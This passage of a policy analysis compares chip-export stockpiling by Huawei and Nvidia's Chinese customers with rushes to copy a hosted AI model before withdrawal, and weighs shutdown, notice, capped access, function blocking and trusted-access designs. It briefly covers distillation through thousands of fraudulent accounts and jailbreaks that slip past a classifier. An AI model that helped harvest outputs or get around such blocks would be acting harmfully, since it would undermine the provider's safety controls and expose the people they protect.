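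The rule gave factories about 120 days to finish work in progress. Under the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), they needed no licence for chips they had started making before May 15 and shipped by September 14. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that the delay was meant to spare foreign factories immediate economic harm.

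The exemption covered an order only if the factory had begun work on it, though Fortune (2020) described it as covering orders placed before May 15. Huawei therefore could not use the 120 days to order more of its own chips and could only press TSMC to finish those already in production. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in July that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since May 15, Caixin (2020) reported.

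The evidence that Huawei placed a last-minute order with TSMC is weak. The Financial Express' *Huawei to stockpile more chips as US tightens technology restrictions* repeats Taiwanese reports of a $700 million order, which an unnamed analyst said Huawei placed just before the rule. Chinascope's *Huawei Placed Emergency Order with TSMC* cites a report that dates the order to May 18, three days after the rule, and Japanese sources who said TSMC refused it. Even if accepted, the order would equal only about 7% of TSMC's revenue for that quarter.

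On August 17, with four weeks left before the cut-off, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) announced wider restrictions and the addition of 38 Huawei affiliates to the blacklist. Only goods already in transit could go to those affiliates without a licence, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The new rule also covered ready-made chips from other designers, which analysts had expected Huawei to fall back on. In the stocking-up formula, this removed most of the substitute's value after Huawei had lost the chance to order more of the original.

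### Stocks built before the rule

Huawei had done much of its buying by then. At the end of 2019 it held chips and other components worth 167.4 billion yuan ($23.5 billion), according to company figures in Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020). That was 73.4% more than a year earlier, while revenue grew 19.1%. If the stock had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have been worth about 115 billion yuan, so ordinary growth doesn't account for about 52 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) of it.

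Stockpiling probably accounts for most of that gap. Huawei's *2020 Annual Report* describes safety stocks as a routine precaution against changes in demand, supply problems and natural disasters, but a routine policy wouldn't explain such a sudden jump. Preparations for new 5G mobile networks may explain part of the gap. But the 2018 figure may already include some stockpiling, which would make the true excess larger.

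According to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use* (2020), unnamed sources told Nikkei that Huawei began stockpiling at the end of 2018, soon after Canada arrested its chief financial officer. The United States had also sanctioned ZTE, a Chinese competitor, earlier that year. If the sources are right, Huawei started about five months before the United States blacklisted it and nearly a year and a half before the rule that cut it off from TSMC.

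In late 2019, TSMC began making more of Huawei's Tiangang chips, which run the radios in 5G base stations, and it shipped over 2 million before the cut-off, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. The orders were so large that TSMC executives, not recognising that Huawei was stockpiling, wondered whether they had underestimated world demand. The report relies on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment.

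Trade data can't show how much of the buying was stockpiling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei’s Chip Stockpiling Bring China’s 2018 Trade Surplus Down?* notes that China's imports from its main chip suppliers had usually grown more slowly than its electronics exports. In 2017 and 2018, these imports grew faster than that trend. This fits the reports of stockpiling, but higher chip prices explain part of the increase, and the change began in 2017, before the US sanctioned ZTE.

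The pandemic makes 2020 just as hard to interpret. In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), the chief executive said that all the company's customers were trying to secure their supplies because of Covid-19. TSMC's revenue was flat from the first quarter to the second, but Huawei could still have rushed to buy chips, because TSMC's factories were already busy and could make more for one customer mainly by making less for others.

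### How long the stocks lasted

In March 2020 Huawei said only that it had "large-scale reserves", according to China Banking News' *Huawei's Sales Revenues Rise 19.1% YoY in 2019*. Its chairman, Guo Ping, was a little more specific in September, the South China Morning Post (2020) reported. The press and analysts gave other estimates. *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) quoted one of them six months after the cut-off.

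| Date | Who gave the estimate | Chips covered | How long they would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Unnamed sources, in CnTechPost | Intel and Xilinx chips for servers and base stations | 18 to 24 months |
| June 2020 | Analysts, in Caixin | Huawei's own designs | Until the end of 2020 |
| September 2020 | Huawei's chairman | Chips for business equipment | No date, but "adequate" |
| October 2020 | Unnamed sources, in TechCentral | 5G base station chips | Through at least 2021 |
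| March 2021 | An analyst, in Barrett | Phone chips | Until March or June 2021 |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates arises because they cover different products. A stock of 2 million chips could keep the base station business going for more than a year. Huawei's phones needed hundreds of millions of chipsets a year, and these were already in short supply in August 2020, before the deadline, according to the company's consumer chief in Fortune (2020). Leaked figures in PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* suggest that TSMC delivered fewer than 9 million of Huawei's newest phone chips in time. Huawei had shipped about 240 million phones the year before, though only its most expensive models would have used that chip.

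Huawei's choice of products fits the formula fairly well. Phone chips go out of date within a year or two, while base stations stay in service longer, and the Intel and Xilinx chips had no long-term alternative. But factory capacity could also explain why Huawei ran short of phone chips first.

Barrett reports that stockpiling helped to cut Huawei's cash flow by 61.5% in 2020, to $5.4 billion. By the fourth quarter Huawei's revenue was 11% lower than a year earlier, so the stockpile delayed the damage but did not prevent it.

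Outsiders can't easily tell when a stockpile has run out, because the buyer may have found another way to get the same goods. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found an advanced TSMC-made processor in Huawei's latest AI chip, according to Fortune (2024). Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect. TSMC had stopped shipments to another customer that it suspected of passing chips to Huawei. Similarly, a provider that finds a rival's model imitating its own long after a withdrawal couldn't easily tell whether the rival used old training data or got it through someone else's account.

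### A month's notice cut to six days

On October 17, 2023, the United States announced export limits on a wider range of AI chips, effective November 17. They covered Nvidia's A800 and H800, which the company had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule also covered its more powerful A100 and H100, among others, and applied to dozens of countries.

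Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). About $5 billion of orders were at stake. This is the clearest case in the chip trade of a seller rushing deliveries during an official notice period. But the report covers Nvidia's plans and includes no figure for how many chips it shipped.

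On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately to its data-centre chips above a certain level of performance, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports. This cut the notice period from 31 days to six. The change seems to have left out the RTX 4090, a gaming card also on Nvidia's original list, so officials apparently shortened the notice only for the chips that worried them most.

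Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reports that Nvidia expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand was strong worldwide. Nvidia could sell the same chips to other buyers, but its Chinese customers had no similar alternative. They had also lost 25 days of expected notice when the date was brought forward, which gave them good reason to order before the next announcement. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, learned from Claude Fable 5's repeated extensions that an announced date could be pushed back.

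### The H20 orders of early 2025

Nvidia then sold China the H20, a weaker processor that the limits still allowed. Liu reports in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban. On April 9, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China.

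The $16 billion counts orders, not deliveries. *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*, from Tom's Hardware, compares it with Nvidia's average of about $4.3 billion a quarter from China over the previous year, which makes it look very large. Nvidia (2025) later published what it had sold, and Fortune (2025) reported the company's forecast of lost sales.

| | Billions of dollars |
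|---|---|
| Average quarterly revenue from China, previous financial year | 4.3 |
| H20 orders reported for January to March 2025 | 16 |
| H20 sales from late January until the licence rule | 4.6 |
| Further H20 sales blocked in the same quarter | 2.5 |
| Sales Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter | 8 |

Nvidia's deliveries to China don't appear to have grown unusually fast. Without the licence rule, it would have sold $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter, about 66% more than its average quarterly revenue from China the year before. Its worldwide revenue rose 69% from the same quarter a year earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures use different baselines and the Chinese average includes other products.

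The orders are better evidence of a rush. They come to slightly more than the $15.1 billion that Nvidia would have earned from the H20 over two quarters, so customers may have been ordering about six months ahead. Fear of a ban is one explanation. Another is booming demand for the low-cost AI models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, to which Reuters attributed a surge in orders in a February report, according to techpartner.news' *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips* (2025). Some customers may also have expected a shortage and ordered more than they needed, hoping to receive at least part of their order. The published figures can't separate these motives.

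TechNode (2025) cites a lower figure from Nikkei of $12 billion for about a million chips ordered by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. At that price of $12,000 each, Nvidia's $4.6 billion of sales would be about 380,000 chips. If these figures are right, most of the chips the three companies ordered never arrived. The cut-off came with no notice period they could use, so they had bought any stockpiled chips beforehand. US rules still restricted Nvidia's sales to China in May 2026, although the government had begun to allow some older chips (Fortune, 2026).

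### Why buyers start before the announcement

A buyer can wait for an official announcement only if the notice period will be long enough to buy everything it wants. Suppose a company wants 2 million extra chips and its supplier can make 10,000 extra a day, so the order takes 200 days to fill. If the company could count on 120 days of unrestricted buying after the announcement, it would have to start 80 days before it. If it expects no usable notice, as Huawei should have for its own designs, it has to start 200 days before.

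Copying a hosted model takes much less time. At the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, collecting 42 million exchanges would take 14 days. Someone who could rely on two weeks' notice could wait for the announcement, but someone who expected only three days' notice would have to start 11 days before it. Since they wouldn't know the date, they would have to act on rumours. A provider known for sudden withdrawals might therefore see a smaller rush after each announcement, but more copying whenever users suspected a withdrawal was coming.

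Acting on a rumour makes sense even if the rumour is probably false. The output for those 42 million exchanges would cost about $4.2 million at Fable 5's prices. If having the answers after a withdrawal were worth $42 million, buying them would break even at a 10% chance of a sudden cut-off. The threshold would actually be lower, because the harvester could still train on the answers if the model stayed. Similarly, Huawei could still build phones from chips it had bought too early, though the chips would slowly go out of date.

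Unlike a stored chip, which can still do everything it could when new, saved answers are only a sample of what a hosted model can do. But a harvester can use them to train any number of models, while each chip can go into only one device. The expense that limited Huawei's stockpile would hardly limit a harvester.

An AI rush would probably begin closer to the cut-off than the chip rushes did, because TSMC needed months to build up Huawei's stock. The chip cases are better evidence that well-funded buyers learn from what happens to others. Huawei took the sanctions on ZTE as a warning, and the export-control order that took Fable 5 offline may have had the same effect on foreign companies that use other American models. Alibaba has experienced both chip and model cut-offs, as a buyer of H20s and, according to Anthropic, as the largest copier of Claude.

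Huawei bought so early that the months just before May 15, 2020 are a poor baseline for measuring its rush to buy. The comparison would have to start before the end of 2018.

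## Which ways of withdrawing a model limit the rush, and what do they cost?

Huawei could stockpile chips for more than a year because its suppliers kept filling its orders. The provider of a hosted AI model can refuse extra requests because every request passes through its own systems or those of its cloud partners. It can close registration, cap use or block requests about a dangerous subject on the day it announces a withdrawal. These measures also make the model less useful to legitimate customers, so the provider has to choose whom to restrict and how much warning to give.

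### An early plan for emergencies

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues published an early framework for these choices, which sorts the possible restrictions into five kinds and describes how a provider should prepare. The provider should decide what evidence would trigger a restriction and who may order one. It should also agree on fallbacks, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff, with customers whose work affects people's safety. Its contracts should let it restrict the model and should suspend its uptime promises when it does, so that it doesn't come under financial pressure to put a dangerous model back online.

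The framework doesn't cover the possibility that users will rush to use a model before it is withdrawn. It mostly assumes that the provider will act as soon as it confirms the danger and tell customers at the same time.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats these restrictions as one layer of defence among several. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes a formal process for withdrawing AI systems, in which a named officer is responsible for the risk that remains afterwards. For a dangerous model, that would include the risk from anything people saved while they had access. The field still lacks standard, tested procedures for AI incidents, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so a provider that had to withdraw a model today would probably have to improvise.

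### Shutting down at once

An immediate shutdown, like that of Claude Fable 5, cuts everyone off without notice. This leaves almost no time for a rush and creates no extra exposure, as long as the provider's cloud partners also switch the model off. It can't recover anything people saved earlier.

This seriously harms legitimate users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that businesses that had built the affected models into their work had to stop mid-task in June. Customers usually have no contractual remedy when a government orders a withdrawal, and their plans for supplier failures had not covered that possibility.

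These drawbacks can also make a provider slow to act. O'Brien and colleagues expect lost revenue, damage to reputation and less cautious competitors to discourage shutdowns. If a provider spends 14 days looking for a cheaper solution before shutting a model down, risky use continues just as it would during a 14-day notice period, but customers get no time to prepare.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. By their classification, nobody stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, and in 340 of those someone could have stopped it with existing means. Most of the incidents involved harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, so the figures are a poor guide to how a leading developer would treat a dangerous model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the US government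 lacks proportionate options between those two extremes.

### Giving public notice, with or without limits

The simplest alternative is to announce a date and leave access unchanged until then, as providers do for routine retirements. Microsoft sets each generally available model's retirement date at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and emails customers with active deployments at least 60 days beforehand. A date known that far ahead gives harvesters no sudden reason to hurry. But a provider can't schedule a safety withdrawal before it knows about the danger. If it announces one later and leaves the model fully available, existing users can stock up and curious newcomers can join them.

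A provider can keep the notice period but limit the rush by closing the model to new accounts and capping how much each existing account can use. Both limits have to start when the withdrawal is announced. When OpenAI notified developers on May 7, 2026 that it was closing its fine-tuning service, it stopped accepting training jobs that day from organisations that had never run one, so no new organisation could start in response to the news.

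Microsoft also closes models to new customers before retiring them, but its rules differ between services. In its current Foundry catalogue, customers that have already deployed a model version can create more deployments after Microsoft marks it as deprecated, while other customers can't deploy it. Microsoft applies this test to each subscription, so opening a new one doesn't help a company get access. Its classic portal allows no new deployments of a deprecated model, though existing ones keep running until retirement. These rules control who can start using a model, but don't cap how much existing customers use it.

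The cap is harder to design. Anthropic linked one group of distillation campaigns to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a provider allowed every account 100 requests a day, those accounts could send 2.4 million requests a day, even if most had been idle before. A cap based on each account's own recent use would prevent a surge from idle accounts, but a harvester already working at full speed could continue. The provider would also need an upper limit, with exceptions for large customers it has checked.

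Closing registration makes bans more effective, because harvesters can't open new accounts to replace the ones they lose. Suppose a harvester collects 1.6 million exchanges a day and the provider bans a tenth of its remaining accounts each night. The harvester would collect about 12 million exchanges in 14 days, compared with 22 million if it could keep opening new accounts. It might buy or steal other people's accounts instead, and these would become more valuable once nobody could open a new one.

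Legitimate customers still have time to switch, but growing businesses may reach their caps. Customers also need extra requests to compare the old model with its replacement. The provider could allow extra requests for these tests, though harvesters would try to claim them too.

### Removing only the dangerous function

If only some of a model's abilities are dangerous, the provider can block those immediately and leave the rest running. Users can't rush to use the blocked abilities, because they are already gone by the time users hear about the change. When Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, Anthropic sent blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told users each time. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest limiting which tools a model can use or which tasks it can carry out by itself.

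Developers already restrict functions in response to less dramatic problems. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to AI incidents, describes how OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answers about personal problems after criticism of how it handled users in distress.

People whose work needs the blocked function, including security defenders, lose it immediately. Other users have some harmless requests blocked. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier still can't reach the most dangerous abilities. The wider it makes this safety margin, the more often it blocks ordinary programmers' requests.

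The block can fail if someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only one kind of request, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The block also leaves harvesters free to keep collecting ordinary exchanges, so this design protects much better against direct misuse than against distillation.

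### Keeping trusted users on

Under trusted access, the provider cuts off everyone except users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Mythos 5 first returned this way. Providers can also restrict access from the start, which avoids a public withdrawal later. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google did this in September 2026 with its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's cloud service has special terms, with procedures for consent and for revoking access, for some other advanced models, including Mythos and Fable.

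OpenAI has a similar commercial arrangement under its ordinary retirement policy. In some cases, developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying to reserve dedicated computing capacity. For a dangerous model, the provider would instead have to choose customers based on why they need it and how well they can protect it.

Trusted access fails if an attacker gets into an approved account. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company considers keeping access open for approved customers but shuts the model down completely for this reason. Checking customers also takes time, so a provider that starts only after it discovers the danger may leave hospitals and security teams waiting for weeks. Small businesses and volunteers who maintain free software may never get approved.

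The list also needs an end date, which Britain's exception for co-proxamol lacked.

### Warning critical users in secret

A provider could privately warn a few critical users before cutting off all users on a single day. O'Brien and colleagues recommend sorting customers into tiers and contacting those in safety-critical work first. Their recommendation is for emergencies, but a provider could give these customers days or weeks of notice. Security researchers who find a software flaw similarly tell the affected suppliers before the public, so that the suppliers can prepare a fix.

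However, an AI model's customers can't fix it. They can only prepare to work without it, while attackers can keep using it. Two weeks of private warning therefore creates as much extra exposure as two weeks of public notice.

The plan may also leak. Harvard Law Review describes the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 as secret, but Bloomberg published it four days after Anthropic received it. Reporters had a reason to look for that letter because the shutdown was already public, so a plan that nobody had heard of might stay secret for longer. Still, each extra customer who is warned makes a leak more likely. If each customer independently has a 1.4% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of a leak is 13% with ten customers and about 50% with 50.

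If the warning leaked, people with good connections would hear first. A harvester with a contact at one of the warned companies could start copying the model days before ordinary customers heard about the withdrawal. The warned companies could also stockpile the model's outputs.

### The six designs under the same assumptions

This section compares the designs using an invented model. The numbers below are illustrative, and every design that includes a warning gives 14 days' notice.

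- A thousand businesses depend on the model, and each needs 10 days to switch. One in five ignores a public notice until access ends.
- A hundred risky uses a day get past the safeguards. This rises by 30% once the deadline is public.
- One harvester collects 1.6 million exchanges a day, or 3 million once it knows about a deadline.
- Limits on accounts and volume prevent four-fifths of both increases, but cost 100 growing businesses a tenth of their service.
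- Removing the dangerous function prevents 95% of risky uses. Fifty businesses need 10 days to replace it, and the others lose 2% of their service to false alarms.
- Trusted access keeps 100 businesses on. Two risky uses a day come from their accounts, and harvesting stops.
- Fifty critical customers get the private warning and switch in time. There is an even chance that the news leaks after seven days.

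| Design | Extra exposure (risky uses) | Rush (further risky uses) | Exchanges harvested (millions) | Disruption (business-days lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Public notice, unchanged access | 1,400 | 420 | 42 | 2,000 |
| Public notice with limits | 1,400 | 84 | 26.3 | 2,140 |
| Dangerous function removed | 70 | 0 | 22.4 | 766 |
| Trusted access | 28 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
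| Private warning | 1,400 | 105 | 27.3 | 9,500 |

*Illustrative numbers. Risky uses and exchanges cover the first 14 days. The last row averages over the chance of a leak.*

Adding limits to a public notice is worthwhile here. It prevents 336 risky uses and keeps the harvester from collecting 15.7 million exchanges, in exchange for 140 business-days.

To rank all six designs, the provider has to decide how much each kind of harm matters. Suppose a million harvested exchanges do as much harm as 20 risky uses, and ten lost business-days do as much harm as one risky use. The first column of the next table adds up each design's harm on that basis. Each of the other columns changes one assumption.

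| Design | Starting assumptions | Disruption matters 5 times as much | Removing the function prevents only half of risky uses | Harvesting matters 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Public notice, unchanged access | 2,860 | 3,660 | 2,860 | 10,420 |
| Public notice with limits | 2,224 | 3,080 | 2,224 | 6,962 |
| Dangerous function removed | 595 | 901 | 1,225 | 4,627 |
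| Trusted access | 928 | 4,528 | 928 | 928 |
| Private warning | 3,001 | 6,801 | 3,001 | 7,915 |

*Illustrative totals, in units of the harm from one risky use. Lower is better.*

Removing the dangerous function ranks first if the block works well and harvesting does little harm. Otherwise, trusted access ranks first. If disruption is given much more weight, notice with limits rises from fourth place to second.

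The ranking also depends on the length of the period compared. The restricted model is still running after 14 days, so some risky use and all the ordinary harvesting continue. Under the starting assumptions, trusted access ranks above it after about 23 days. However, the totals leave out what legitimate users gain from keeping a better model, which could be large over a year.

The private warning looks bad partly because the table counts a lost day at a hospital the same as a lost day at any other business. If a lost day counts 100 times as much for each critical customer, the total for an immediate shutdown rises from 1,000 to 5,950, while the private warning's total stays at 3,001. But trusted access still totals 928 if all 50 critical customers are on the approved list. A provider that knows its critical users well enough to warn them privately can usually keep serving them and cut off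 everyone else.

### When attackers can use another model

These totals assume that withdrawing the model prevents the harm. Suppose four-fifths of the risky use and harvesting would move to another model that works equally well. That share of the harm would happen whichever design the provider chose. If we count only the remaining fifth of the harm, the total for notice with limits falls from 2,224 to 616, below the 1,000 for an immediate shutdown. A sudden withdrawal is therefore easiest to justify when the model can do something dangerous that no other available model can.

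The other model may also have weaker safeguards, which is why Zhipu switched from Fable, according to Anthropic. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the Japanese lab Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls, and the US defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to its customers, according to Lawfare. Malicious users who switched to open-weight models would be beyond any provider's control.

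O'Brien and colleagues recommend alerting other developers, because their models may have the same problem. The alert helps only if those developers act too, and they may prefer to take the departing customers.

### The arguments over notice

In an open letter, security professionals argued that the Fable 5 order weakened defenders without doing much to stop attackers, because GPT-5.5, other Claude models and China's Kimi had similar abilities (keepingpacenews, *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*). With two weeks' notice, defenders could at least have finished checking important code, but attackers could have used the same two weeks. That is a reason to prefer trusted access, although notice would still help defenders the provider doesn't know, such as volunteers.

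Continuity matters most where an outage could injure someone. A clinic that uses a model to sort urgent messages, for example, needs time to bring in staff or test a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues would require such customers by contract to have a fallback, but they recognise that some will prepare badly. If a clinic does, it seems better to let it keep using the model for a while than to hold it strictly to its contract, because its patients would otherwise suffer for a mistake they didn't make.

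Customers who have paid for a model and built products on it can reasonably feel cheated when it disappears overnight. Refunds and service credits can offset some of their loss, and O'Brien and colleagues advise working out the cost of these before release so that it doesn't deter a provider from acting. People who might be victims of an attack also have a claim to fairness, because they never agreed to extra risk so that someone else could switch models more conveniently, and refunds can't undo the harm an attack would do to them.

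Sudden withdrawals also damage trust. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that they encourage customers to look for other suppliers, and reports the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Two weeks' notice would have addressed only part of his concern, because the US government could still have ended access. Clear rules on who can order a withdrawal, what evidence they need and what right of appeal there is would probably do more to address it. These rules don't need to include a published count of misuse cases, which could set off a rush.

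How much notice is reasonable depends mainly on whether the danger is serious, irreversible and specific to that model. If Anthropic was right that every model it tested could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, two weeks' notice would probably have done little harm. If a model could give many people a workable design for a pandemic virus, even a day's notice would be hard to defend. When the evidence is unclear, a provider can block the suspected function at once and investigate before deciding on anything more drastic.

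### Who can order a withdrawal, and must they warn users?

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, as far as its contracts allow. Governments have few powers designed for withdrawing models. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service. Only one of those requirements, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, covers general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

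The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this as the last of three steps, after demanding documents and testing the model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026.

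The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page doesn't require notice to users or a waiting period. The Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider first, and the Commission can accept binding promises to reduce the risk instead of ordering a withdrawal. If news of such talks leaked, users would in effect get an unplanned notice period. Christoph adds that the unit in charge of the riskiest models is small, which could slow its work.

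No AI-specific US law gives the federal government power to switch off a commercial model. A June 2026 executive order asks officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and Perez notes that the order expressly avoids authorising mandatory approval. The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called these controls "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available.

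In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible. But the software never leaves the country, so it is unsettled whether a foreigner who sends a prompt to an American data centre receives an export. Rasser reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on June 23.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a clearer power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Perez explains that it would also allow narrower orders, such as suspending one pattern of use. The bill had not become law by October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had still not published its own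 framework for advanced models that month, so the public could not tell which models it covered.

Officials could not count on cutting off a data centre's electricity instead. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US authorities have no quick and lawful way to do this, and that backup power could keep the data centre running anyway.

China comes closest to requiring notice. Since July 2026, providers of human-like chat services have had to notify users before a service ends, according to Perez. Under the same rules, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, which could leave little time for a warning.

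Developers' commitments mostly let them decide when to withdraw a model. OpenAI can override its minimum notice periods for safety reasons. Microsoft won't extend ordinary retirement dates, but it can shorten the notice if a model has a security problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits each of them to restrict or withdraw a model if it judges the model's systemic risks unacceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to remove a model from the market "as a last resort" without stating exactly what would trigger this. A customer that needs guaranteed notice, or a place on the approved list, should therefore try to get it written into its contract.
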